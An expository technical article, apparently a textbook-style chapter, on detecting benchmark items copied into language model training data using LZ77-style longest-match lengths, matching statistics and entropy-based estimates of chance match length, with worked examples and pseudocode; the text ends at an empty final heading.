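# LZ77-style match lengths as a check for benchmark items copied into language model training data

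## Copied test questions and how they are looked for

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text, called its corpus, to predict what comes next. It processes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Large corpora contain trillions of tokens, and much of their text is collected from the web. Researchers test what a trained model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. An item is one question or task, together with any answer options. The score is usually the share of items that the model answers correctly.

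People read that score as an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions that were absent from its training. The estimate is too high if some of the items were in the corpus. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's items without having seen them. If a tenth of the items are in its corpus and it has memorized their answers, the score rises to 64% with no change in ability. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, cite a more extreme case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten pre-2021 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, but none of the more recent ones. Newer problems may be harder, but that alone would hardly explain a fall from 100% to zero.

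Zhang and colleagues list several ways that copies get into a corpus. Benchmark makers publish their items on sites such as GitHub, where web crawlers collect them. Many items quote material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. When researchers test a model through a developer's servers, the developer may store the questions and train a later model on them. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports finding entire benchmarks in that corpus, often in the code portion, because public GitHub repositories hold copies.

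### Presence, memorisation and effect on the score

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, whole or in part, in the corpus. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, define it in nearly the same way, as "any leakage of the evaluation data within the training data". They also separate copies of the question alone from copies that include the answer. Not everyone uses the word so broadly. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, describe work that speaks of contamination only where the overlap improves performance. That narrower usage merges questions that are better kept apart:

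- Is the item in the corpus?
- Has the model memorised it?
- Did the copy raise the score?

Memorisation is a trained model's ability to reproduce a text from its corpus. Models reproduce some of their training text word for word under certain prompts, but they may not memorise a test item that appears in it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether an item that occurs once among 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model any unfair advantage. The answer is not obvious and may depend on the model's size.

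*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes two tests where overlap with the training data did not clearly inflate the score. LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, had substantial genuine overlap, yet the model's score on the items without overlap was within 0.5% of its score on the full test. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the researchers flagged 29% of the items, and the score fell by three percentage points once they removed them. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the researchers suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, not memorised. They could not prove this, and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

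A search of the corpus can show only whether a test item is in it. Testing whether the model memorised the item requires examining the model's output, and testing whether copying affected the score requires comparing the model's answers on copied and uncopied items.

### The fixed-length rules

Most searches for copied test questions look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens or words, that the test shares with the training data. The developer chooses n in advance. Later work followed the example of three such rules, from the reports on GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4.

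OpenAI's researchers tried to delete all overlaps with benchmarks from the corpus before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in place. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the remaining overlap instead. They put all words in lower case, stripped punctuation, and set the n-gram length n for each benchmark to the 5th percentile of its item lengths. For ordinary tasks, they used a minimum of 8 to avoid accidental matches and a maximum of 13 for what *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* calls "performance reasons", presumably the amount of computation required. An item that shared a single n-gram with any document in the corpus was "dirty", and every other item was "clean". Flagging too many items did little harm, because the researchers wanted a set of clean items they could trust.

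Google's rule for its PaLM model required more overlap. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the PaLM team picked ten benchmarks that were at risk because of how they were built. The team counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the corpus, even if they were in different documents.

For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead of words. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team removed all spaces and symbols from both the items and the corpus, then drew three random 50-character substrings from each item, or took the whole item if it was shorter. The team flagged an item if any of its substrings appeared in the corpus. The search left out the answers and sometimes the answer options. The report says this may add false positives, and that the search can miss a real copy if the wording differs slightly.

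An invented item shows how far the rules can disagree:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. A climber boils an egg for six minutes at a high camp and finds the yolk still runny. How should she change the cooking time?

The item has 38 words and therefore 31 overlapping 8-grams. Without spaces and punctuation, it has 153 characters and therefore 104 possible substrings of 50 characters. Suppose the corpus contains just one of the following documents, and n is 13 under the GPT-3 rule.

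| Document in the corpus | Longest shared run | GPT-3 rule | PaLM rule | GPT-4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia article with the item's first sentence and nothing else from it | 13 words | dirty | clean (6 of 31 8-grams, 19%) | 14% chance of a hit |
| School worksheet with the whole item, but "five" for "six" and "soft" for "runny" | 19 words | dirty | clean (15 of 31, 48%) | 58% chance of a hit |
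| Complete copy | 38 words | dirty | contaminated (31 of 31) | certain hit |

Under the GPT-3 rule, the item is flagged as contaminated for all three documents, even though the encyclopaedia article contains neither the question nor the answer. If the last word of that sentence in the article were different, the shared run would shrink to 12 words and the item would count as clean. Under the PaLM rule, the item counts as clean for both the article and the worksheet. That seems right for the article, but the worksheet contains nearly the whole question. Under the GPT-4 rule, the result for the article and the worksheet depends on which substrings are drawn at random.

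The final count of "dirty" items doesn't show how long each overlap was. With a cut-off of 13 words, a 13-word overlap and a complete copy of a 38-word question each count as one dirty item.

This happened on a large scale with GPT-3, where the rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the corpus contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that closely followed the GPT-3 procedure, lists 962 of 1,000 validation items as dirty in the first round of ANLI, a benchmark about whether one statement follows from another. The GPT-3 researchers had flagged 200 of 1,000 items in that round's test set. The corpora and item sets differed, so the two figures need not conflict, but neither count indicates whether the corpus contained copied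 questions or only copied background.

The 13-gram check is still in use, and it finds real problems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic items shared a 13-gram with the training data, because both came from the same pool of problems. Removing those items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. Other researchers have replaced the yes-or-no result with a graded one but still use a preset length. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character substrings from the whole item, one starting at each word. It labels the item clean if fewer than 20% of them appear in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious otherwise.

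### Measuring the longest match instead

The alternative to testing for a match of preset length is to measure, at each position in the item, the length of the longest string that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. The compression method LZ77 does a similar search, finding the longest earlier match for the text it is about to encode.

For the invented item, the longest match would be 13, 19 or 38 words, depending on the document. Someone who needs a yes-or-no verdict can still choose a cut-off after seeing the lengths, and a different one for another benchmark.

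No published study appears to have applied LZ77 by name to benchmark contamination, so the case for it rests on similar methods. Singh and colleagues' LONGEST-MATCH score is the share of an item's tokens that belong to its longest match. They prefer a single match to a sum of all matches because the sum can be high for an item nobody copied, if many short pieces of it appear in unrelated places. Stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" have the same effect. *WinoWhat* (2025) uses the longest match to locate possible copies. For each of 1,267 items of the WinoGrande benchmark, the researchers found the longest n-gram that occurred in an open corpus, extracted the text around it, and had another language model check whether the full item was there. The language model check catches copies interrupted by a stray line break, which would cut an exact match short.

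There are three situations in which the method should be expected to fail.

**Paraphrase.** In the worksheet, changing two of 38 words cut the longest match in half. A thorough rewording could leave no match longer than a few words while still revealing the same question and answer. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates differences in wording, and its results give a rough idea of how much exact search misses. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and the tolerant search added 36. At least one of the additions involved a shared problem template, so the 36 are not all reworded copies. The count also excludes paraphrases too loose for the tolerant search to find.

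Match length is weak evidence of copying when an item is very short. "What is the capital of Australia?" has six words, so its longest match can't exceed six, and any large corpus probably contains the whole sentence whether or not it contains the benchmark. The GPT-3 researchers had this problem with word puzzles, for which they had to lower the n-gram length to 2. Many of the hits were trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", where the reversed word is the word itself.

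LZ77-type compressors usually look for matches only within a sliding window of recent text. A training corpus is much longer than this window, so the compressor would miss any copy outside the window. Using the method on a real corpus therefore requires replacing the window with a way to search the whole text.

Searching for copied test questions requires access to the training corpus, which most leading developers do not give outsiders. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers in 2024 and found usable information about the overlap between training and test data for nine. Four of the nine had open training data, and the other five had analyses published by their developers. Disclosure has since got worse, at least among the large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and found that none disclosed this overlap for its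 flagship model. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, all of which Zhang and colleagues had credited with usable information for earlier models. Eight of the 13 also scored zero on a group of five indicators about the properties of their data, one of which is whether any third party has direct access to it.

New laws have not changed this much. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" one. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures broad and vague at best; OpenAI's disclosure lists categories such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets. Outsiders can't search a summary for a test question, so for closed models they can at most search an open corpus built from similar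 web pages. A long match there shows that the item was in circulation, but not that the closed model's developer trained on it.

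## How LZ77 match lengths become a contamination score

LZ77 compresses text without losing any of it. Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published the method in 1977, and the ZIP and PNG file formats still use versions of it. When a text repeats an earlier passage, LZ77 replaces the repetition with a short reference to that passage. A contamination check needs only the search for earlier occurrences, and it must restrict that search to the training corpus.

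### The 1977 algorithm

The encoder that Ziv and Lempel (1977), in *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression*, describe reads a text from left to right through a buffer of fixed size. One part of the buffer, the window, holds the symbols that the encoder has just dealt with. The other part holds the symbols that come next. The encoder repeats four steps:

1. For each position in the window, count how many symbols from there on agree with the upcoming text before the first difference.
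2. Pick the position with the highest count.
3. Output three values: how far back the match starts (the offset), the length of the match, and the symbol that follows the match in the upcoming text.
4. Move past the match and the extra symbol.

The extra symbol ensures that the encoder advances even when nothing matches.

Ziv and Lempel use the string 001010210210212021021200 as an example, with a nine-digit window and the next nine digits in view. The window starts full of zeros.

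| Step | Window | Upcoming text | Longest match | Output (offset, length, next symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000000000 | 001010210 | 00 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 000000001 | 010210210 | 010 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 000010102 | 102102120 | 1021021 | 3, 7, 2 |
| 4 | 210210212 | 021021200 | 02102120 | 7, 8, 0 |

Each output takes five digits, so 20 digits replace the original 24. All four matches are longer than their offsets. In step 3, the match starts three digits back but runs for seven, so it reaches into the upcoming text. Decoding still works because the decoder copies one digit at a time, so the first three digits it copies are then available to be copied again.

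Many later versions drop the extra symbol and output a single symbol only where nothing matches. Kempa and Puglisi define LZ77 this way in *Lempel-Ziv Factorization*. Their example splits zzzzzapzap into the phrases z, zzzz, a, p and zap. Without the extra symbol, each phrase is either matched text or a single new symbol, which makes phrases easier to use as a measure of copying.

### Match lengths at every position

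A compressor uses match lengths only at the positions where its phrases start. The complete list, with a length for every position, is called the longest previous factor array, or LPF. ("Factor" here means a run of consecutive symbols.) Crochemore and Ilie (2008), in *Computing Longest Previous Factor in linear time and applications*, define LPF[i] as the length of the longest string that starts at position i and also occurs starting at some earlier position. For their example string, the array is:

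```
position   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13
symbol     a  b  b  a  a  b  b  b  a  a  a  b  a  b
LPF        0  0  1  1  3  2  4  3  2  3  2  2  2  1
```

The match lengths determine the LZ77 phrases. Starting at position 0, LZ77 takes the match at the current position, or one symbol if the match length is 0, then moves to the position just after it and repeats. The resulting phrases are a, b, b, a, abb, baa, ab, ab.

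Comparing every position with every earlier one would take time proportional to the square of the text's length. Crochemore and Ilie avoid this with a suffix array, a list of all positions in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each. Positions where the text continues the same way are close together in the list. To find the longest earlier match for position 6, the algorithm checks only two candidates: the nearest entry above it in the list that comes earlier in the text, and the nearest such entry below it. Any other earlier position lies beyond one of these two in the list, so it can't give a longer match. The candidates for position 6 are positions 2 and 1, and position 1 gives the match of four symbols, bbaa.

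A second shortcut reduces the total time to linear, meaning proportional to the length of the text. If a match of four symbols starts at position 6, then a match of at least three starts at position 7, because removing the first symbol of a repeated string leaves a repeated string. The algorithm can therefore continue each comparison from where the previous one stopped, which it does separately for the upper and lower candidates. Building the suffix array also takes linear time.

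### Restricting the search to the corpus

The obvious way to apply this to a benchmark is to place the corpus before the item and encode the item with LZ77. Some compressors already support this on a small scale. Marteau (2026) notes in *On the Adaptive Covering Complexity of Strings* that zlib, Zstandard and Brotli let users load a preset dictionary, a text that counts as history before compression begins.

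But LZ77 would also find matches within the item. Suppose a physics question has these two answer options:

> A. The current through the lamp doubles and the voltage stays the same.
>
> B. The current through the lamp doubles and the voltage falls to zero.

When the encoder reaches option B, it finds a nine-word match in option A. The item would appear to contain a nine-word copy even if no document in the corpus shared more than three consecutive words with it. Multiple-choice options, tables and computer code often contain this kind of repetition.

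The check should therefore count only matches that start in the corpus, with a separator after the corpus so that they also end there. The search has to ignore the item's own positions from the start, by looking up and down the sorted list for the nearest entry that belongs to the corpus. Computing the ordinary LPF array and then deleting the matches that point into the item isn't enough, because the array keeps only the longest match for each position. Deleting a nine-word match in option A could hide a seven-word match in the corpus.

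The resulting list of lengths is known as the matching statistics of the item with respect to the corpus. If Q is an item of m tokens and C is the corpus, then

MS[i] = the largest ℓ for which the string Q[i], Q[i+1], …, Q[i+ℓ−1] occurs in C,

and MS[i] = 0 if even the single token Q[i] is absent. Gao (2021), in *Computing Matching Statistics on Repetitive Texts*, gives a small example: for the text aaabbbcc and the pattern ccabb, the matching statistics are 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. The idea is older than language models. Chang and Lawler introduced it to find approximate occurrences of a pattern in a text, a common task in genetics, where sequencing errors and natural variation interrupt exact matches. Some definitions store more than the length. *An Efficient Data Structure and Algorithm for Long-Match Query* (2025) also records a position in the text where each match occurs. For contamination work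 this is valuable, because a researcher can open the document and see whether it contains the question or only some background.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures how much of a model's output already occurs in its training data. For each position, it uses the length of the longest match that ends there, whereas matching statistics use the longest match that starts there. With the corpus "hello$world$", where $ marks the end of a document, the string "lloyd" gets the lengths 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 by the first method and 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 by the second. Both lists have a maximum of 3 and a mean of 1.4. The two methods give the same maximum and mean for any text. The means are equal because each list adds up to the number of substrings of the text, counting repeats, that occur in the corpus.

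Merrill and colleagues also show how to derive fixed-length results from such a list. A run of n tokens starting at position i occurs in the corpus exactly when MS[i] is at least n. GPT-3's rule therefore flags an item when its largest value is at least n, and PaLM's rule flags it when at least 70% of the positions where an 8-gram can start have a value of 8 or more. A researcher who has the list can try any n without searching the corpus again.

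### Why the phrases alone are not enough

LZ77 parsing greedily takes the longest match available at each step and continues after it, which can split a longer match that starts slightly later. Take the corpus "abcXbcdefg" and the item "abcdefg". The greedy parse first takes "abc" (length 3), because "abcd" is not in the corpus, and then "defg" (length 4). The matching statistics are 3, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the longest match is "bcdefg", with six symbols. Similarly, in Crochemore and Ilie's example, the four-symbol match at position 6 never becomes a phrase because the phrase that starts at position 4 already covers position 6.

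Greedy LZ77 parsing can miss a longer match that starts at a later position. The Stanford Data Compression Class's *Universal Compression with LZ77* describes "lazy" parsing, in which the encoder checks whether a longer match starts one position later and, if so, outputs one symbol before using that match. In the class's tests, lazy parsing compressed better than greedy parsing at every minimum match length. But it can still miss the longest match, which may start several positions later.

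The longest greedy phrase is always at least half as long as the true longest match. To see why, let the true longest match have M tokens and start at position s.

- If a greedy phrase starts exactly at s, the parse takes all M tokens and misses nothing.
- Otherwise, a phrase that started before s runs into the match and covers its first k tokens. That phrase has at least k + 1 tokens.
- The next phrase starts inside the match, with M − k of its tokens still to come. Those tokens occur together in the corpus, since they are part of a string that does. The greedy parse therefore takes at least M − k tokens.

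The two phrases together have at least M + 1 tokens, so the longer one has more than M/2 tokens. In the example, 3 + 4 = 6 + 1, so this bound can't be improved.

A greedy parse can thus rule out long copies. If its longest phrase has 10 tokens, no match is longer than 19. In ordinary text the loss is usually much smaller than half, because the phrase that runs into a copied passage is typically a common expression of a few words. The loss approaches half only when two long matches of similar length overlap.

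There is little reason to accept even a small loss, though. According to Kempa and Puglisi, almost all the algorithms in a survey of LZ77 parsing compute the match length at every position anyway and then select the ones they need. A phrase's starting position can't be determined in advance, because it depends on the lengths of all the phrases before it.

### Three scores from one list

The matching statistics of a 38-word item are 38 numbers. To compare items, one needs a single number for each, and there are at least three natural choices:

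- **Longest match:** the largest value in the list, in tokens.
- **Share:** the longest match divided by the number of tokens in the item. This is the idea behind Singh and colleagues' LONGEST-MATCH.
- **Phrase count:** the smallest number of pieces from which one can build the item, where each piece is a string from the corpus or a single token.

Greedy parsing is the right way to count phrases. *On the Approximation Ratio of Ordered Parsings* (2018) reports that the greedy parse produces the fewest phrases whether or not copies may overlap their sources, and Marteau proves the same when a fixed reference text is also available. The proof works by exchange. If another division of the item starts with a shorter phrase, replacing that phrase with the greedy one can't increase the number of phrases. The greedy phrase covers some of the phrases after it and may cut off the beginning of another,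 but what remains of a cut phrase is still a string from the corpus. Repeating the exchange turns the other division into the greedy parse.

The invented 38-word item about boiling an egg on a mountain shows how the scores differ. Its middle sentence is "A climber boils an egg for six minutes at a high camp and finds the yolk still runny."

This example assumes that the longest match in unrelated documents is four words at every position, or all the remaining words when fewer than four are left in the item. Real lengths would vary, but a constant keeps the arithmetic simple. The corpus also contains one of the documents below.

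| Document in the corpus | Longest match | Share | Phrase count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None related to the item | 4 | 11% | 10 |
| First sentence only | 13 | 34% | 8 |
| Whole item, with "five" for "six" and "soft" for "runny" | 19 | 50% | 5 |
| Whole item, with "five" for "six" | 19 | 50% | 3 |
| Whole item, with the last word changed | 37 | 97% | 2 |
| Whole item | 38 | 100% | 1 |

Replacing "six" with "five" changes a word near the middle. The first phrase is the 19 words before it. The second is "six minutes at a", which comes from an unrelated document. The third is the remaining 15 words, which come from the copied document again. The changed word halves the longest match, from 38 words to 19, while a change to the last word would have shortened it by only one. The phrase count is less sensitive to position, since it is 3 for the change near the middle and 2 for a change to the last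 word.

More generally, if somebody copies an item of m words and replaces k of them, the copied words form at most k + 1 runs. The longest match therefore has at least (m − k)/(k + 1) words, and the phrase count is at most 2k + 1. For the climber item with two replacements, the longest match has at least 12 words and the phrase count is at most 5. Replacing the 13th and 26th words would leave three runs of 12 words each, so GPT-3's 13-word rule would classify the item as clean. The phrase count would still be at most half of what it is without a copy.

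In the table, the longest match is also the same for one replacement as for two, but the full list of match lengths differs. With one replacement, 23 of the 31 8-grams (74%) occur in the document, which is enough for PaLM's rule to flag the item. With two, 48% do.

One weakness of the phrase count is that it depends on the length of unrelated matches, which grows with the corpus. If unrelated documents matched eight words at a time instead of four, an uncopied item would need only 5 phrases, the same as the copy with two replacements in the table. A raw count also means little without the item's length, since 10 phrases are many for 38 words but few for 400. Dividing the length by the count gives the mean phrase length, which is easier to compare. For the 38-word item, it is 3.8 words when nothing is copied, 12.7 with one replacement in the middle, and 38 for a complete copy.

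A low count also does not mean that the phrases came from the same document. An item that splits into three phrases might be a slightly altered copy of one text, or it might match quotations from three different web pages. Recording a source for each phrase, as LZ77 does with its offset, would help. However, the search may return only one of many sources for a phrase, so a researcher would have to check whether any one document contains most of the phrases.

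Work on genomes offers some evidence that phrase counts measure similarity well. In *Hierarchical Relative Lempel-Ziv Compression*, Bille, Gørtz and colleagues (2022) use relative Lempel–Ziv, which cuts one string into phrases, each the longest match found in a reference string. With the reference actccta, for example, the string ctctcc has two phrases, ctc and tcc. They counted the phrases needed to build one genome from another and used the counts to choose which genome to use as the reference for which. On 10,000 *E. coli* genomes, this took roughly half as many phrases as the best single reference they tried. Genomes of one species are far more alike than web pages, so the result doesn't show how well phrase counts would separate copied from uncopied questions.

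Like the other two scores, the phrase count must exclude copying within the item. Marteau shows that if an item needs k phrases from the reference alone, allowing it to copy from its own earlier text can reduce the count to as few as 1 + log₂ k, rounded up, because each new phrase can at most double what is already there. A string that repeats a reference text 1,024 times can need 1,024 phrases without self-copying and 11 with it. An uncopied item that needs 10 phrases could drop to 5.

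Singh and colleagues' measure can instead handle changed words with a mismatch budget, which lets a match continue past a set number of substituted tokens. With a budget of one, the copy with "five" for "six" would count as a 38-word match. The budget covers only substitutions, so if the copy had "about six minutes" instead of "six minutes", every later word would be one place out of line and the match would soon use up its budget.

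### The procedure in pseudocode

```
normalise every document and the item in the same way
text  = doc_1 + SEP + doc_2 + SEP + ... + doc_N + SEP
index = suffix array of text

for i = 1 to m:                  # m = number of tokens in the item
    MS[i] = length of the longest start of item[i..m] found in text

longest = max(MS)
share   = longest / m

phrases = 0
i = 1
while i <= m:
    phrases = phrases + 1
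    i = i + max(1, MS[i])
```

The item is not part of the text, so it can't match itself. The researcher builds the index once and searches it for every benchmark item. To find MS[i], the program looks up where item[i..m] would fall in the sorted list and compares it with the entries on either side. Each lookup is a binary search, which halves the range at every step, so a corpus of a trillion tokens needs about 40 steps. *Lempel-Ziv Factorization Using Less Time & Space*, by Chen, Puglisi and Smyth, describes a similar search for ordinary LZ77 that narrows the range one symbol at a time.

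### Choices that change the result

**Bytes or tokens.** Searching tokens takes less compute than searching bytes, because a corpus has several times fewer of them. But many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, assign different tokens to a word at the start of a line and the same word after a space, so a match can miss the first token of a copy that begins on a new line. Byte matches avoid this problem but can end in the middle of a word: "the yolk still runs" matches "the yolk still runny" as far as "run". Cut-offs measured in bytes are also hard to transfer between languages. In UTF-8, most Chinese characters take three bytes each, so a 50-byte match covers about 50 letters of English but only 16 characters of Chinese.

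**Case and punctuation.** Lowercasing text and removing punctuation lets a match continue through differences in formatting. It can also erase differences that matter, especially in mathematics and code, where "x > 0" and "x < 0" would become identical and "3.5" could become "35". Singh and colleagues compare four measures, two that normalise the text in this way and two, including LONGEST-MATCH, that don't. On most benchmarks this made no visible difference. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the two measures without normalisation were better at picking out items on which the Pythia models had an apparent advantage. Singh and colleagues suspect that normalisation caused the difference, but they saw this pattern with only one benchmark and one corpus. The item and the corpus must be treated the same way, and changing the treatment later means building a new index.

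**Document boundaries.** Joining documents without a separator creates strings that appear in none of them. In Marteau's minimal example, joining "ab" and "ba" as "abba" creates "abb", which neither document contains. *Spaces, Trees and Colors* (2013), a survey of document search, describes the usual remedy of putting a special symbol after each document and building one suffix array for the whole collection. As long as no item contains that symbol, no match can cross a boundary. False matches across boundaries should be short and rare in ordinary prose, but the separator prevents them with almost no overhead.

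The score depends on which parts of the item are included. Suppose the climber question has four answer options of five words each, which brings the item to 58 words. A web page with the question but not the options would still give a longest match of 38 words, but the share of the item matched would fall from 100% to 66%. A page with the options in a different order would lower the share by a similar amount. Singh and colleagues append only the correct option to the question, which avoids the problem of order and focuses on the text that would help a model most.

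The problem is worse for reading comprehension. If a 38-word question comes with a 400-word passage, a page with only the passage gives a share of 91%, and a page with only the question gives 9%. These scores are nearly the reverse of what a researcher wants, since the passage is often public text and the benchmark's makers wrote the question. Scoring the passage, the question and the answer separately solves this, and it requires only one search for the whole item. If a part ends at position e, the match length from position i within that part is the smaller of MS[i] and e − i + 1, the number of tokens left in the part. A researcher can use these lengths to calculate whether the corpus contains the question alone, the passage alone, or the question together with its answer.

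## Theory: how long a match chance alone produces

The arithmetic for the climber question used an assumed length of four words for matches between an uncopied item and unrelated documents. A real check needs a better figure, because a match is evidence of copying only if it is longer than the matches between unrelated texts. Information theory gives an estimate of that length from the size of the corpus and the predictability of the text.

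### Entropy rate and redundancy

An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare events carry more than common ones. The entropy of a choice is the average information over its possible outcomes. *The Word Entropy of Natural Languages* (Bentz and Alikaniotis, 2016) uses the example of translating "the" into German, which has six forms of the definite article. The entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, if all six are equally likely, and zero if the sentence allows only one.

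The entropy rate, written H, is the average information per token once the preceding text is known. It is lower than the entropy of single words, because context makes the next word easier to predict. Bentz and Alikaniotis estimated both for texts in about 1,000 languages and found averages of 9.3 bits per word without context and 6.0 bits with it.

Redundancy is the fraction by which the entropy rate H falls short of its maximum. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the maximum is log₂ V bits per token, which a source reaches only if all tokens are equally likely and independent. Redundancy is therefore 1 − H/log₂ V. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 15.6 bits, so a text with an entropy rate of 1.8 bits per token is 88% redundant.

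Redundant text repeats itself, so match lengths can be used to measure entropy. In the Bible's "the heavens and the earth and the earth was waste", the match at the second "and" is three words long, because "and the earth" has already occurred. Bentz and Alikaniotis obtained their 6.0 bits from such matches. At each word, they divided the logarithm of the number of preceding words by the match length plus one, then averaged the results. The theorem behind this method can also be used to estimate match length from entropy.

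### The match-length theorem

*Some asymptotic properties of the entropy of a stationary ergodic data source* (Wyner and Ziv, 1989) connects match lengths with the entropy rate for sources that are stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if the probability of a string does not depend on its position in the text. It is ergodic if any sufficiently long sample contains every string about as often as its probability implies.

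Let L be the length of the longest string that starts at the current position and also occurs in the previous n tokens. As n grows,

L / log₂ n → 1/H, so that L ≈ log₂ n / H for large n.

Wyner and Ziv proved that the ratio is close to 1/H with probability approaching 1. In *Entropy and Data Compression Schemes* (1993), Ornstein and Weiss proved the stronger result that the ratio converges for almost every sequence the source can produce. They also showed that Lempel–Ziv parsing cuts most of a long text into phrases of roughly this length.

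The reasoning behind the formula has three steps:

1. A typical string of L tokens has a probability of about 2^(−LH), because each token contributes H bits on average.
2. A string of probability p recurs after 1/p positions on average. Dębowski (2023), in *Repetition and recurrence times*, attributes this result to Mark Kac. The typical string therefore recurs after about 2^(LH) positions.
3. The previous n tokens contain the string if its latest recurrence lies within that distance. Jain and Bansal (2014), in *On Match Lengths, Zero Entropy and Large Deviations*, state this as an exact equivalence between recurrence times and match lengths. The longest match is thus the L at which 2^(LH) is about n.

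Tosses of a fair coin have an entropy rate of one bit per toss. After about a million (2^20) tosses, the next 20 or so will typically repeat a sequence that has already occurred. Another million tosses would lengthen the typical match by only one toss.

### Worked values for training corpora

The Pile, an open corpus used to train the Pythia models, contains n = 334 billion tokens, so log₂ n is 38.3. Merrill and colleagues use an entropy rate of 1.8 bits per token, based on the lowest prediction errors that language models had achieved on the Pile. The chance length is 38.3/1.8, or about 21 tokens. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, log₂ n is 43.8, and the chance length at the same entropy rate is about 24 tokens.

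| Entropy rate (bits per token) | Chance length, 334 billion tokens | Chance length, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 44 |
| 1.8 | 21 | 24 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |

At 1.8 bits per token, a corpus 45 times as large adds only three tokens to the chance length, while halving the entropy rate doubles it. The entropy rate is also less certain than the corpus size. A model's prediction error on new text overestimates the entropy rate unless the model is perfect, so the true rate could be below 1.8 bits and the chance length above 21 tokens. Duplicates between the Pile's training and test text lower the estimate, since a model can predict memorised text with very little error.

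At a fixed entropy rate, matches go from likely to unlikely within a few tokens. Each extra token divides the expected number of occurrences by 2^1.8, or about 3.5. In the Pile, the expected number is about 17 for a typical 19-token string, 1.4 for 21 tokens, 0.1 for 23 and 0.01 for 25.

These values apply to a match at one chosen position. A contamination score usually takes the longest match in the item, which gives chance more opportunities. With m starting positions in the item and n in the corpus, there are mn pairs. The expected number of pairs that agree for L tokens is about mn × 2^(−LH), and it falls to 1 when

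L ≈ (log₂ n + log₂ m) / H.

Taking the best of m positions therefore adds about log₂(m)/H tokens to the chance length. When H is 1.8 bits per token, this is 2.9 tokens for 38 positions and 4.8 for 400. The addition is slightly smaller for a short item, because a 24-token match can't start near the item's end. If a benchmark has 1,000 items of 38 tokens each, the longest chance match in the benchmark should be about 30 tokens.

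To keep the expected number of chance matches below α, a researcher can raise the cut-off by log₂(1/α)/H tokens. For a 38-token item checked against the Pile with α = 0.01, the cut-off becomes (38.3 + 5.2 + 6.6)/1.8, or about 28 tokens.

### The 23-gram bound

Merrill and colleagues derive a similar figure in a different way, without letting the corpus grow to infinity. They wanted to know what share of the n-grams in a new text must be absent from the corpus if nobody copied anything. (In this derivation, n is the length of the n-gram and |C| is the number of tokens in the corpus.)

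If every possible next token has a probability of at most q given the preceding text, then the probability that n new tokens match a particular n-gram from the corpus is at most qⁿ. The corpus contains at most |C| different n-grams, and the probability of matching any of them can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |C|qⁿ. The new n-gram is therefore absent from the corpus with a probability of at least 1 − |C|qⁿ.

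Real text contains tokens that are almost certain, such as the second half of a split word. Merrill and colleagues allow for this by applying the limit q to only a fraction r of the tokens in each n-gram. The other tokens may be completely predictable. The bound becomes

P(absent) ≥ 1 − |C| × q^(rn).

They set r to 0.9 and q to 2^(−1.8), so an average token contributes at least 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 bits. The bound rises above zero at 38.3/1.62, or about 23.6 tokens, which explains their statement that almost all n-grams of 23 or more tokens should be new. (The last formula in their derivation has log r in place of the factor r. That version would give about 20 tokens, so their figure seems to come from the correct one.)

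"Almost all" is a slight overstatement at 23 tokens, where the bound is still below zero and so doesn't guarantee that any 23-grams are new. It guarantees that at least 34% of 24-grams are new, 93% of 26-grams and 99% of 28-grams. The Pile's held-out test text violated the bound, which Merrill and colleagues take as evidence of contamination, while text written after the Pile was collected did not.

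Setting q to 2^(−1.8) assumes more than an average of 1.8 bits per token. It requires that at nine positions out of ten, even the most likely next token has a probability of at most 29%. If three quarters of the tokens carried no information and the rest carried 7.2 bits each, the average would also be 1.8 bits, but only a quarter of the tokens would meet the condition. With r = 0.25, the bound would start at 38.3/(0.25 × 7.2), which is again about 21 tokens, provided that every n-gram contained its full quarter of informative tokens. Real n-grams vary, and a string from a stock phrase or a legal notice may contain hardly any. Merrill and colleagues call their assumption "possibly strong" and the result a first-pass bound.

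### Lempel–Ziv without a probability model

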